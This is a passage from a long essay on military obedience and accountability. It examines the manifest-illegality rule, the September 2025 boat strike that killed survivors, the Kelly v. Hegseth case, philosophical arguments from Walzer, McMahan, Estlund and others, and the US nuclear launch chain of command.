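American military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys one risks punishment. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual adds that subordinates need not screen orders for questionable points of legality.

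Part of the reason is that soldiers often can't see the information behind an order. A pilot told to bomb a bridge cannot see the intelligence that made it a target, and if pilots could refuse until they had seen it, the army could carry out few such attacks. An army also has to act quickly and together, which it can't do if every order is open to debate. And it would be unfair to make people obey under threat of punishment, then punish them for failing to spot a legal error that their commander and his lawyers had missed. Some philosophers use the same arguments to defend obedience on moral grounds.

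These reasons don't apply to an order to shoot a captured child. No secret report could make that lawful, and nobody needs a lawyer to know it. An army can also maintain discipline while requiring soldiers to refuse to murder people. The test assumes that subordinates can see what an order will do, but a nuclear launch crew, for example, may not be able to.

Many orders are unlawful without being plainly so. A soldier who obeys such an order in good faith has a defence. Refusing it is no offence, because American law punishes disobedience only of lawful orders, but the soldier who refuses risks prison if a military judge later rules that the order was lawful. The rule therefore favours obedience whenever there is doubt. It excuses some people whom Guerrero would blame for acting despite their doubts, and convicts some whom a volitionist would excuse because they never knowingly did wrong.

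### The strike of 2 September 2025

The shipwreck cases became relevant again when American forces began destroying boats that they suspected of carrying drugs from Latin America. The first strike, on 2 September 2025, targeted a boat off Venezuela with eleven people on board. By September 2026, the strikes had killed 227 people, according to *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026). They were still going on at the end of November, when one killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

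The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) gives the fullest account of the command centre. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed an order directing special operations forces to sink suspected smuggling boats and kill their crews. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, directed the attack from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. His deputies were with him, along with specialists in intelligence, targeting and munitions, and the command's senior lawyer, an army colonel. He consulted the lawyer and then gave the order to SEAL Team 6, an elite Navy unit.

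The boat had already turned around, apparently because the people on board had seen an American aircraft, according to a CNN report archived by Airwars. The first missile broke it in two. When the smoke cleared, live video showed the commanders two men clinging to the wreck. The men pulled themselves onto the overturned hull and waved. About forty minutes went by. Bradley asked the lawyer whether he could lawfully attack again and then ordered a second strike, which killed both men. Two more missiles sank what was left.

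Nearly everything else about the second strike is disputed, including what Hegseth ordered. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth order on first Caribbean boat strike, officials say*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, quoted a person with direct knowledge of the operation as saying that "the order was to kill everybody." The story's sources said that Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with Hegseth's order. The Pentagon's spokesman called the account false. In a closed hearing in December, Bradley denied receiving any such order, according to lawmakers from both parties cited in Bloomberg Government's *Admiral Denies ‘Kill All’ Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025). Hegseth told reporters that he had not seen any survivors, blaming fire, smoke and "the fog of war," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He and President Trump said they had not known about the second strike.

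The reason given for the second strike also changed. Joint Special Operations Command first told the White House that it aimed to sink the boat and remove a hazard to navigation. Just before Bradley testified, a source told ABC News that the survivors were salvaging drugs, might have been in contact with other boats, and were "still in the fight." Bradley and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then reportedly testified that the survivors were not thought to have any communications equipment. Different officials may have been describing the same decision badly, but the changes make the final version harder to trust.

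It is also unclear who was on the boat. A drug enforcement official told the Post that eleven was a strangely large crew for a boat that needed the space for cargo, and that some of those aboard may have been migrants. According to The Intercept (2026), a senior officer on the Joint Staff said in a classified briefing that some may have been human trafficking victims. The administration has always maintained that they were members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang.

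The lawyer's advice is known only through Bradley. A lawmaker who attended one of his briefings told The Intercept that Bradley said the lawyer had called a second strike lawful and that, after an initial debate, nobody in the room dissented.

### The defence of the second strike, and the case against it

The administration's defence starts from the claim that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. On that view, smugglers are enemy fighters and their cargo is a military target because it funds the enemy's war. Bradley testified that he wanted to destroy the wreck, which still seemed to contain cocaine. The survivors were trying to turn it upright, and he reasoned that they might float to safety, be rescued and go back to trafficking. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who heard the testimony, called the strike lawful and necessary.

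In *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike*, Anderson and Orpett (2025) assume for the sake of argument that there was an armed conflict, and still find the defence inadequate. The law of war protects people left helpless by shipwreck unless they keep fighting. A wounded man who picks up a rifle and aims it loses this protection, but the two survivors only tried to right a piece of wreckage. If the possibility of rescue were enough to remove the protection, almost any shipwrecked sailor could be lawfully attacked.

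If the drugs were the target, and not the men on top of them, the strike had to satisfy the proportionality rule. Anderson and Orpett ask what military advantage was worth two lives when the boat could not move, the men had no radio, and any cocaine had been in the sea for forty minutes. The court in Hamburg sentenced Eck to death although he, too, had said he was aiming at wreckage.

Just Security's backgrounder also rejects the claim that there was an armed conflict. It argues that cartels are not organised armed groups in the legal sense and that there had been no hostilities between them and the United States. On this view, the rules of law enforcement applied, and officers could kill only to stop an imminent threat to life or something comparably grave. A group of former military lawyers reached much the same result by considering both possibilities: if there was an armed conflict, the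 reported orders were war crimes, and if there was none, they exposed everyone down to the person who pulled the trigger to prosecution for murder. NationofChange's *Hegseth order to “kill everybody” triggers war crimes alarms* (2025) summarises their statement.

Shipwrecked people don't have to surrender to be protected, so the dispute over whether the men were surrendering matters less than it may seem. A US official said Bradley did not see their waving as a "two-arm surrender," while a lawmaker who watched the video thought at least one of them had used both arms.

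All this makes the order for the second strike look manifestly unlawful. The Pentagon's manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order.

The first strike is a harder case. Dale Russell thinks its illegality was apparent from the order itself, to kill suspected criminals who could have been stopped and arrested. Just Security's *US Servicemembers' Exposure to Criminal Liability for Lethal Strikes on Narcoterrorists*, written within weeks of the strike, is more hesitant. It concedes that an ordinary servicemember might not see a strike ordered by the President as patently illegal, but adds that every recruit learns never to make civilians the object of an attack, so a judge could well decide otherwise. The first strike was probably unlawful, but a sailor would need legal research to work out whether drug smuggling can amount to an armed conflict.

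### What the rule asked of the operator, the staff and the admiral

The operator who fired the second missile had the least say in the decision, and nobody has made public what he or she could see. If it was the same video that the commanders were watching, it showed two men on a hull, and the operator could no longer presume that the order was lawful. If the order was simply to sink a wreck, and nothing on the screen suggested that people were on it, the operator could presume that the order was lawful. Hearing that a lawyer had approved the strike would have been reassuring, but it would not have changed what the screen plainly showed.

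The operator could also have questioned the order without refusing it. The Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations encourages personnel to ask questions through appropriate channels, and warns them not to read an order as implicitly authorising a violation if another reading is reasonably available. Reporting two survivors on the wreck and asking whether the order still stood would have carried little risk. Anderson and Orpett mention that an outright refusal could have led to the loss of a career, a court-martial and, in time of war, possibly even a death sentence if a court found that the order had been lawful.

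A staff officer's legal responsibility depends largely on when he did his part. Under American military law, an accomplice must know that someone is committing an offence and intend to help. An analyst who tracked the boat before the first missile may have helped with an unlawful attack, but he did not thereby help to kill survivors whom nobody had yet seen. But the people who stayed in the room for the next forty minutes knew about the two survivors and had time to object. Dale Russell argues that silence can itself be a dereliction of duty when regulations require a person to speak.

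The lawyer was the staff member best placed to object. Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces, told The Intercept that a legal adviser whom the commander sees as always saying no would typically be reassigned. Trump had dismissed the armed forces' top uniformed lawyers early in his second term. Anderson and Orpett think the purpose was to make the remaining lawyers compliant. If so, the people who did this share responsibility for any bad advice that followed.

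Bradley had a live picture, plenty of time and a lawyer beside him, and he could have chosen not to strike. He would also have trouble pleading superior orders. His testimony that Hegseth never ordered everyone killed protects Hegseth, but it makes the second strike Bradley's own decision. If the Post's sources were right, he was ordered to leave no survivors, but the manual prohibits such an order. He could try to rely on the standing order to kill the crews, since Hegseth has said that his earlier orders authorised the second strike, but that order could not lawfully apply to the crew once they were shipwrecked. His remaining defence is that he trusted his lawyer, and its strength depends on exactly what he told her and what she replied. An official at his command told The Intercept that Bradley was happy to take responsibility for his decisions.

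### Prosecuting only those in authority

A future government that wanted to prosecute people for the campaign would have hundreds or thousands of potential defendants, from admirals to the logisticians who moved the missiles. Just Security's *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (2026) proposes charging only commanders and "others in authority."

The phrase comes from federal statutes that descend from naval regulations John Adams drafted in 1775. They require those in authority to set an example of virtue and honour, watch over the conduct of their subordinates, suppress immoral practices, and look after the welfare of the people under them. Under the proposal, a prosecutor would use these duties as a first filter, before considering the usual questions of evidence and each person's role. Anyone this filter excludes would face at most a reprimand, or their own conscience.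 The proposal relies on statutes Congress passed long before the strikes in the hope that prosecutions would look less like political revenge.

For the campaign as a whole this seems sensible. The people in authority knew more, could object more safely, and made the decisions that left the operators with little to decide. (The statutes also list subordination among the virtues a commander must display, which is a little awkward.) But the filter fits the second strike badly. An operator who could see the two men was the last person able to save them, and if people in that position never face trial, the duty to refuse is only advice to them. The Leipzig court convicted the subordinates but reduced their sentences, an approach that would keep the duty and still put most of the blame on the commander.

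### The promise of immunity

Prosecutors would first have to deal with a secret opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose interpretations of the law bind the rest of the executive branch. Three sources told Reuters that, under the opinion, personnel who take part in the boat strikes are immune from prosecution (*DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops*, 2025). Officials told The Intercept (2025) that the department produced it to protect people up and down the chain of command, while senior military and civilian lawyers were questioning the strikes.

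Lawyers call such an opinion a "golden shield." Wendel's *Golden Shields* explains that ignorance of the law is normally no defence, but prosecuting a person who reasonably relied on an official opinion that his conduct was lawful would violate due process. For a soldier, this nearly restores the defence of superior orders, except that he relies on the government's view of the law instead of his commander's order.

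There are several reasons to doubt that the opinion protects those involved in the second strike. Government officials told The Intercept that the responsible official did not sign it until days after 2 September, so at most Bradley's staff could have relied on a draft or on what someone had told them about it. The Post reported that the opinion covers people following orders "consistent with the laws of war," but the dispute is over whether the second strike was consistent with those laws. Anderson and Orpett doubt that the opinion dealt with targeting decisions as specific as this one. A lawyer told The Independent that troops would have protection only under the current administration, since a later one, or a federal judge, could find the strikes illegal.

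That last point may overstate the chance of future prosecutions. If Wendel is right, the protection comes from the Constitution, and a new government could not simply withdraw it from someone who had reasonably relied on the opinion. But such reliance may not be reasonable, since most of the people carrying out the strikes have presumably never read the opinion. The government let members of Congress see it in November 2025 but has refused to publish it, and the American Civil Liberties Union is suing for its release, as its *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* explains.

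The President could also pardon everyone involved, and he has pardoned servicemembers for killings before. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee dropped his inquiry into the September strike within days of Bradley's testimony (Flaherty, 2025, *House Republican drops his inquiry into Sept. 2 boat strikes*). All of this makes obeying an order safer for an operator without reducing the risk of refusing.

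### The lawmakers' video and Kelly v. Hegseth

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress released a video addressed to the armed forces and intelligence services. Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona and retired Navy captain, said, "Our rules are clear. You can refuse illegal orders" (Michigan Public, 2026). If anything, this understates the rule, because a soldier must refuse a clearly illegal order.

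Hegseth called the video seditious. On 5 January 2026 he announced that he was censuring Kelly, and he began a review that could lower Kelly's retirement rank and pension. In his letter he accused Kelly of undermining the chain of command and counselling disobedience. According to ABC News (2026), the White House said that the lawmakers had encouraged troops to defy lawful orders and that Kelly, as a military retiree, was still subject to military law. The lawmakers did not specify in the video which orders they meant, so a soldier could take it as a reminder of the manual or as a hint that some current operation was illegal. The administration evidently took it as a hint.

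Kelly sued on 12 January, arguing that his punishment violated his freedom of speech. The government answered that retired officers do not have the same speech rights as other civilians, but its lawyer admitted at a hearing that he could find no other case of a retiree punished for what he had said (Cronkite News, 2026). On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the Pentagon from disciplining Kelly while the case continued. He wrote that the defendants had trampled on Kelly's First Amendment freedoms and threatened those of millions of other retirees.

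The government appealed, and three appeal judges heard the case on 7 May. The government's lawyer complained that Leon's ruling barred even "modest" action over Kelly's speech. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the actual words of the video the "fulcrum of this entire case," according to NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth’s Claim Against Sen. Kelly*. That article and Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* both reported that the court seemed to favour Kelly.

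Leon's injunction, which protects a retired officer who talks about refusing orders, would not protect a serving operator who refused one. She would have to disobey first and then show a military judge that the order was unlawful.

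## Arguments about obedience and shared harm

If an operator refuses an order, a military judge will ask whether the order was lawful. Whether she was morally right to refuse is a different question, because a lawful order can still be a terrible mistake. Philosophers have mostly studied the moral question through the case of a soldier who fights by the rules in a war his country should never have started. If serving a legitimate state makes it right for him to kill, the same argument may cover an operator who carries out a single mistaken strike. Philosophers also disagree about whether each person is less responsible when a great many people take part in causing harm.

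### Walzer on the moral equality of soldiers

Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, argues that soldiers on opposite sides of a war are moral equals. Even if one army fights for a criminal cause, its soldiers have the same right to kill enemy soldiers as their opponents, and do the same wrong if they kill prisoners. His main reason is that the decision to go to war belongs to the state. Soldiers fight out of habit, fear or patriotism, and many are too young to have made a moral decision. But they have some choice about how they fight, and they are responsible for that.

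Walzer's hardest case is Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals, whom he discusses in an extract reprinted in the Open University's *The moral equality of combatants*. In October 1942 Hitler ordered his troops to kill all enemy soldiers found behind German lines, and Rommel burned the order. People praise Rommel for this, and Walzer thinks the praise makes sense only if they do not blame him for the war. If he were to blame for it, he would be like a man who breaks into a house and murders most of the family but spares the grandmother.

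The inference seems doubtful, since one can give the intruder some credit for sparing the grandmother and still call him a murderer. David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), raises a more general problem, which he attributes to Lionel McPherson. An army can jail or shoot a soldier for refusing to fight, but also for refusing to kill prisoners. If such threats leave him too little choice to be responsible for fighting, it is hard to see how he could be responsible for killing prisoners under the same threats.

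Walzer makes a better argument based on soldiers' ignorance. He quotes Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century theologian, who held that a prince cannot always explain his reasons for a war, and that the state would be in danger if his subjects refused to serve until they were satisfied that the war was just. This helps defend a soldier who is unsure about the war, but does much less for one who knows it is unjust.

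### McMahan's reply

Jeff McMahan rejects the whole doctrine in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a 2006 lecture that he expanded into the book *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that a person attacked without cause does not lose the right to life by fighting back, and neither do soldiers who resist an unjust invasion. The invaders who kill them are therefore killing innocent people, however carefully they follow the rules of war. Killing innocent people is normally wrong even for a good purpose, and the invaders' purpose is bad.

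McMahan considers whether consent or coercion could give soldiers a right to kill. Boxers agree to take punches, but people defending their homes have not agreed to let invaders kill them. Roman gladiators may have been entitled to kill each other, since both would have died if they refused to fight. Soldiers would be in that position only if commanders on both sides were ready to kill everyone who refused, which almost never happens. A lesser threat may excuse a soldier to some degree, but it cannot give him a right to kill someone else.

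McMahan also thinks that soldiers can seldom rely on ignorance. The more serious an act is, the more a person must do to check that it is permissible, and soldiers know that governments lie about wars. A soldier fighting abroad has further reason for doubt if the local population shelters the enemy. A volitionist would answer that a nineteen-year-old who never thought of checking is not to blame for failing to check. This need not defeat McMahan's argument, which is mainly about whether the killing is wrong, because the killing can be wrong even if the nineteen-year-old has an excuse.

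Other critics worry about the effect on armies. In *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers*, Cheyney Ryan (2011) objects that McMahan gives too little weight to institutions, because a democracy needs to know that its soldiers will defend it. In *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience*, Yitzhak Benbaji (2011) defends the traditional rules as an arrangement that leaves everyone better off.

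In *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, McMahan (2011) answers that it is hard to think of a democracy that lost a just war of self-defence because its soldiers had misguided scruples, while obedient soldiers have fought a great many unjust wars. He concedes that humanitarian interventions would become harder to mount and that armies probably could not let soldiers withdraw during combat. He also says that a soldier who has a moral revelation in the middle of a battle should not trust it until he has had time to reflect. That advice concerns doubts about a whole war. An operator may learn the decisive fact, such as the presence of a child in the doorway, only while she is looking at the target, but recognising it takes much less reflection than judging a war.

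### The jailer and the honest mistake

Estlund's position lies between Walzer's and McMahan's. He imagines a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television and knows that the jury convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors did their best. Jason could let the man escape from his twenty-year sentence without anyone finding out that it was deliberate. Estlund thinks that he should keep him in prison, and builds an argument for soldiers on that judgement:

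1. A jailer ought to carry out a fair court's sentence even when he knows that it is mistaken.
2. He ought to do so because an honest and competent process has already examined whether the prisoner deserves it.
3. A democracy with open debate can examine the justice of a war in a comparable way.
4. A soldier therefore ought to obey such a state's order to fight, even if he knows that the war is unjust.

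To support the second step, Estlund imagines citizens voting to imprison people they dislike. The procedure is fair in a sense, because everyone has one vote, including the defendant. But Jason could no longer say that someone else had looked into the man's guilt, a requirement Estlund calls the honest mistake standard. Nazi soldiers could not meet this standard, because they had no reason to think that anyone in their government was trying to ensure justice.

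Even a good process has authority only within what Estlund calls a range of error. Jason must not boil a prisoner in oil, whatever the court says. In war, soldiers might have to obey an order to give prisoners two meals a day when justice requires three. They might also have to attack someone their commanders had mistaken for a combatant, if the mistake was not too unreasonable. Estlund applies the idea to a soldier who had good reason to believe in 2003 that Iraq was no threat. Assuming the American political system met the standard, the soldier had to fight if his government's belief was merely mistaken, but perhaps not if it was irrational or dishonest.

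McMahan agrees that the jailer should not free the prisoner, but he does not think an executioner may kill a man she knows is innocent. Estlund replies that McMahan must then explain why death is so different from twenty years in prison. One difference is that a court can release a living prisoner when it discovers its mistake, and McMahan's jailer is supposed to look for legal ways to get him out. Estlund sets the chance of exoneration aside, but it is probably a large part of why the jailer's case seems easy, and people killed by a missile cannot be released.

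The comparison between a war and a trial is also weak, because a criminal court presumes innocence and hears both sides, while a president whose party controls Congress can get approval for a war fairly easily. In a passage of *Killing in War* quoted by the Mises Institute, McMahan asks what procedural guarantees there are that America's wars will be just, and answers "none." He allows that a Swedish soldier in 2006 might reasonably have let his superiors judge whether a war was just. So he and Estlund disagree partly about how well real governments make such decisions. In *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice* (2010), David Lefkowitz argues that even Estlund's theory allows individuals to assess the justice of their wars.

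Massimo Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, points out another difference. The convict lives under the court's authority and may have a duty to accept even its mistaken decisions, whereas a foreigner has no such duty towards the state that is bombing him.

Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, admits that his view "intuitively rankles" but argues that the alternative has problems too. He imagines that Crushia invades Nukraine with a million soldiers, most of whom had no reasonable choice. The soldiers kill or badly injure 450,000 people, an average of 0.45 per soldier, so at any given moment very few of them are about to harm anyone. If only threats to life and limb can justify killing, Nukraine must surrender almost without a fight. If instead its soldiers may shoot on orders but a private vigilante may not, then an order can make a killing permissible. A critic could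 reply that defending a country's independence justifies the killing, with or without an order. Estlund claims only that neither side can win by calling the other's view absurd.

### Obeying while in doubt

Renzo thinks an order from a legitimate state acting in good faith creates a duty that other duties can override. A soldier should normally obey without weighing the case himself. If he has good reason to believe the order is a mistake, and is sufficiently confident, he must weigh it against his duty not to kill innocent people, and will usually have to refuse. The more likely and serious the mistake, the more carefully he must examine the order.

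In *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy* (2025), Christopher Kutz doubts that soldiers would ever reach that level of confidence, because a government has an answer to every criticism of its wars. Renzo's view would then amount to Walzer's in practice. Kutz also imagines Jose, a soldier who fought in good faith in an unjust war, meeting Hana, a villager whose husband he killed. Kutz argues that Jose can hardly tell her that he was justified and that she should complain to his president. Renzo replies that Jose can regret and apologise for what he did without having been at fault, as a careful driver who hits a child can.

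Estlund's view gives an operator more room to refuse than a soldier who objects to a whole war. He suggests the jailer might be exempt if he had seen the crime himself and knew that the convict did not commit it. Nobody can witness the injustice of a war in that way, but an operator can see that a building is full of patients. In his 2025 article, Estlund also limits his argument to cases where the authority has already considered all the evidence the soldier has.

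The operator who watched a woman carry a child into the clinic had new evidence. If the person who answered her report only rechecked the target list, nobody had considered that evidence, and her obligation to obey the order was much weaker. The operator who fired at coordinates from a hundred miles away had no new evidence, so she could rely on the approval process if it was honest and competent. Four minutes per folder may not have been enough for a competent review, but she had no way of knowing about the limit.

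### Many hands

The strike on the clinic was an example of the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson's 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* discusses the same problem in government and rejects two common solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores that he may have known less than his subordinates, as the commander did here, and blaming the whole organisation treats the person who raised an objection the same as the person who ignored it. Thompson would instead ask what each official's acts and omissions helped to cause, and whether he acted in ignorance or under compulsion. According to a review of *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he judges junior officials by what an average official could have achieved in their circumstances, and places most of the responsibility on those who designed the institution. By this standard, the analyst's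 responsibility depends on what an average analyst could have found in four minutes.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which several people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the strike on the clinic looks fragmented. The analyst may be responsible for the outdated picture, the commander for skipping the vetting, and somebody else for the time limit.

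### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

A person who admits to playing a part in a harm may still say that the part was too small to matter. Jonathan Glover examined this plea in a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. But each has still taken a hundred beans, and the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that a person who causes a hundredth of a noticeable harm is responsible for that hundredth, even if nobody could notice it by itself.

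Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, with each victim attached to a machine. At first, each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not feel the difference made by any single turn, but a thousand turns caused agony. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each victim still gets a thousand turns, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

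On Glover's principle, each torturer causes a thousandth of the agony of a thousand people, which is as much as he caused before. Parfit adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself. This covers a case that Glover's principle does not. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Together they killed him, although neither gunman made a difference to whether he died.

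A chain of command usually differs from Parfit's torture machines, where the torturers' contributions add up so that any one of them is superfluous. An analyst, a commander and an operator each do something that the next person needs. If the analyst had opened the newer picture, or the operator had held her fire, the strike might not have happened. They can say that their part was small, but not that it made no difference, unless someone else would have done the same in their place.

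Glover takes that last possibility seriously, but he also considers the side effects of refusing, such as its influence on other people, which was large in Milgram's experiments. Estlund makes a similar point about a jailer who resigns to avoid carrying out an unjust sentence. Resigning changes nothing for the prisoner, because a replacement will carry out the sentence. But if every replacement is also permitted to resign, nobody is obliged to carry it out.

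### Why shares of blame have no fixed total

Parfit also argues against the idea that each member of a group is responsible for an equal share of what the group does. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, and a fifth person would take your place. If credit were shared equally, you would be credited with saving 25 lives by joining and only ten by leaving, so you ought to join. But then the ten would die, and the rescuers would save a hundred people instead of a hundred and ten.

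Dividing blame equally is no better, since the two gunmen could each reduce their share from a half to a tenth by recruiting eight more people. Others joining in doesn't change what the first gunman did, knew or could have done instead. Compensation does have a fixed total, because the family has suffered one loss, so whatever one killer pays reduces what the other owes. Blame can also be smaller than the harm would suggest. If everyone involved made a reasonable mistake, nobody may be much to blame for eleven deaths.

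### Taking part

In his earlier book *Complicity*, Kutz bases responsibility on taking part in a shared act. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where the city was already burning before many of the crews dropped their bombs. Hardly any airman made a difference to the outcome on his own, but Kutz holds each accountable for what they did together because each intentionally did his part.

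Kutz's principle explains why an analyst is accountable even though somebody else fired. It may cover too many people, since a cook on an air base also does his part, although Kutz allows that people can be accountable to different degrees and in different ways. The legal philosopher John Gardner, by contrast, thinks that an accomplice must make some causal difference, if only by affecting what others do. Kutz's principle is also harder to apply to a mistake. The analyst meant to help destroy a weapons store but helped destroy a clinic. He may owe the families an explanation and an apology, as Jose does Hana, but how much he is to blame still depends on why he did not know it was a clinic.

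Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, discussed a related plea in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. Defendants in such trials said that they had been mere cogs in a machine and that anybody could have replaced them. Arendt thought this was a fair description of bureaucracy, but that a court tries a person and can ask him why he became a cog and remained one. She also denied that adults obey as children do. She argued that an adult who "obeys" a government supports it, and that no ruler could achieve anything without such support, so the proper question for him is "Why did you support?"

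A conscript who fights because he fears a firing squad supports the war in effect, though perhaps not in any sense that deserves blame. Arendt recognised that a slave or a child who refuses to cooperate is helpless, and Walzer thinks that many soldiers are nearly as helpless. Her point that obedience amounts to support is much stronger for an operator who risks only a reprimand. But Estlund could accept it and reply that people ought to support a legitimate state, even when it makes honest mistakes. Arendt's question was easier to answer because she was writing about a dictatorship.

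### When the order is a standing rule

Sometimes nobody orders the particular act. Suppose a rule of engagement allows soldiers at a checkpoint to fire on any car that passes a marker without stopping. The officer who wrote the rule left years ago, and a car is now passing the marker.

This changes little for Walzer, who holds soldiers responsible for how they fight in any case. McMahan would want to know whether the driver has done anything to lose his right to life, and the rule cannot settle that. Estlund's argument becomes weaker, because the jailer can leave the question of guilt to a court that has examined this prisoner, while the people who wrote the rule considered only cars in general. The rule gives the soldier a reason to presume that the car is dangerous, but the soldier still has to look at it.

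The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a driver who meets a red light on an empty road at night ought to stop. Renzo thinks this duty is only a default, which other considerations can easily override when the driver can plainly see that nobody is coming. Victor Tadros argues that coordination does not require an authority, because a machine could coordinate people by issuing random instructions if they had all agreed to follow them. Renzo replies that the agreement would already have solved the coordination problem. Tadros assumes that the machine has no authority, and Renzo does not dispute this.

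Kutz is more comfortable with rules about how to fight than with judgments about whole wars, because soldiers can learn the rules in advance. His example is an order to shell a former hospital that is now said to contain weapons. The soldier should obey if military lawyers have approved the attack and he sees nothing to contradict the intelligence. If he knows it is a working hospital, he must refuse.

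Thompson's approach focuses on the people who wrote the rule and those who kept it in force. They had time to consider that a family might not see the marker. Arendt called bureaucracy "the rule of nobody" and suspected that this made it the cruellest form of government. A commander can listen to a soldier's objection and change his mind, but a soldier who objects to a rule must find somebody with the power to suspend it in the few seconds before the car reaches him.

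## Nuclear launch crews and officers who doubted an order or a warning

American missileers, the Air Force officers who would launch the country's land-based nuclear missiles, work in pairs in underground capsules. Unlike a soldier at a checkpoint, who can look at the car, they would not see what they destroyed. According to the U.S. Department of War, nobody has ordered a missileer to fire a nuclear-armed Minuteman III, the missile now in service, at an adversary. There is therefore no launch to judge, but the Air Force and former officers have described the procedure in some detail. A few people have also doubted a nuclear order or warning, or asked in advance what they should do if they doubted one.

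### From the president to the key

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a National Security Council decision of 1948 and, before that, to Harry Truman's experience with the first bombs. Truman inherited a plan that assumed the bomb would be used on Japan. The Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff approved the order to drop it. Truman neither initiated the bombing nor picked the targets, though he could have stopped it. Knight-Boyle thinks this was probably a major reason he took control of the weapons in August 1945. Sole authority therefore seems to have begun partly as a way to keep the decision from generals.

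If sensors detected an attack, the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. Satellites and radars report incoming missiles. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Bruce Blair, a former missileer, gives their flight time as 30 minutes from the other side of the planet, or 15 from a submarine closer by.
2. The president holds an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders, who brief him on his options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates that he would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.
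3. Officers in the Pentagon's war room listen in and start preparing an order. When the president chooses an option, the duty officer reads out a challenge, and the president answers it from a laminated card known as the "biscuit."
4. The war room sends the order directly to the crews. It is shorter than a tweet and contains the war plan, the timing, and codes that only the military holds.
5. The two missileers compare the codes in the message with those in their safe. If they match, the crew enables the missiles, a step that an Air Force officer quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, compares to cocking a pistol.
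6. The missileers turn their keys at the same moment, which sends a "launch vote" to the missiles. The missiles fire once a second vote arrives from another crew or from an airborne command post.

The missiles leave their silos four minutes after the president's command, according to The Strategist. Discussion of a first strike could last for hours or days, according to an interview in BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), but the crew's part would be the same.

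The crew checks whether the order is authentic. According to War on the Rocks, the military takes matching codes as proof that an order comes from the president or his successor. The codes would match even if the president were drunk, had believed a false alarm or were committing a crime. The message contains no reasons, and missileers do not normally know what their missiles are aimed at. A court applying the manifest illegality test would ask whether an ordinary person could plainly see that the order was illegal, but the order reaches a missileer as a string of characters.

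The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* states the rule as a duty to carry out all legal launch orders. Officials usually add that military lawyers review the war plans in advance. This review gives a missileer some reason to trust an order, but it has the same weakness as the rule at the checkpoint, because a lawyer who approved a plan years ago has not considered whether today's circumstances justify using it. An order that arrived with no crisis in the news would give her some reason for doubt, but only a little, because a surprise attack would also come without a visible crisis.

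### What the two-person rule prevents

Air Force rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes, and the key switches likewise require two people to launch. At Delta One, a Cold War control centre that is now a museum, the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. Since a launch also needs a second vote, a deranged or bribed missileer would need three accomplices across two capsules, or help from the aircraft.

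The rule does not stop a wrongful order that comes with the right codes. The Air Force wants both "nuclear surety", which means that no missile flies without the president's order, and "positive control", which means that the missiles fly if he gives it, despite any obstacle. Several control centres can therefore override one that tries to block an authorised launch. Wiese also describes the screening programme that removes people from nuclear weapons work if they might launch without an order or would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

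The two-person rule, which requires at least two people to carry out a launch order, also does not apply to the president's decision to give one. Dick Cheney, then vice president, said in 2008 that the president "doesn't have to check with anybody."

### Whether one crew's refusal matters

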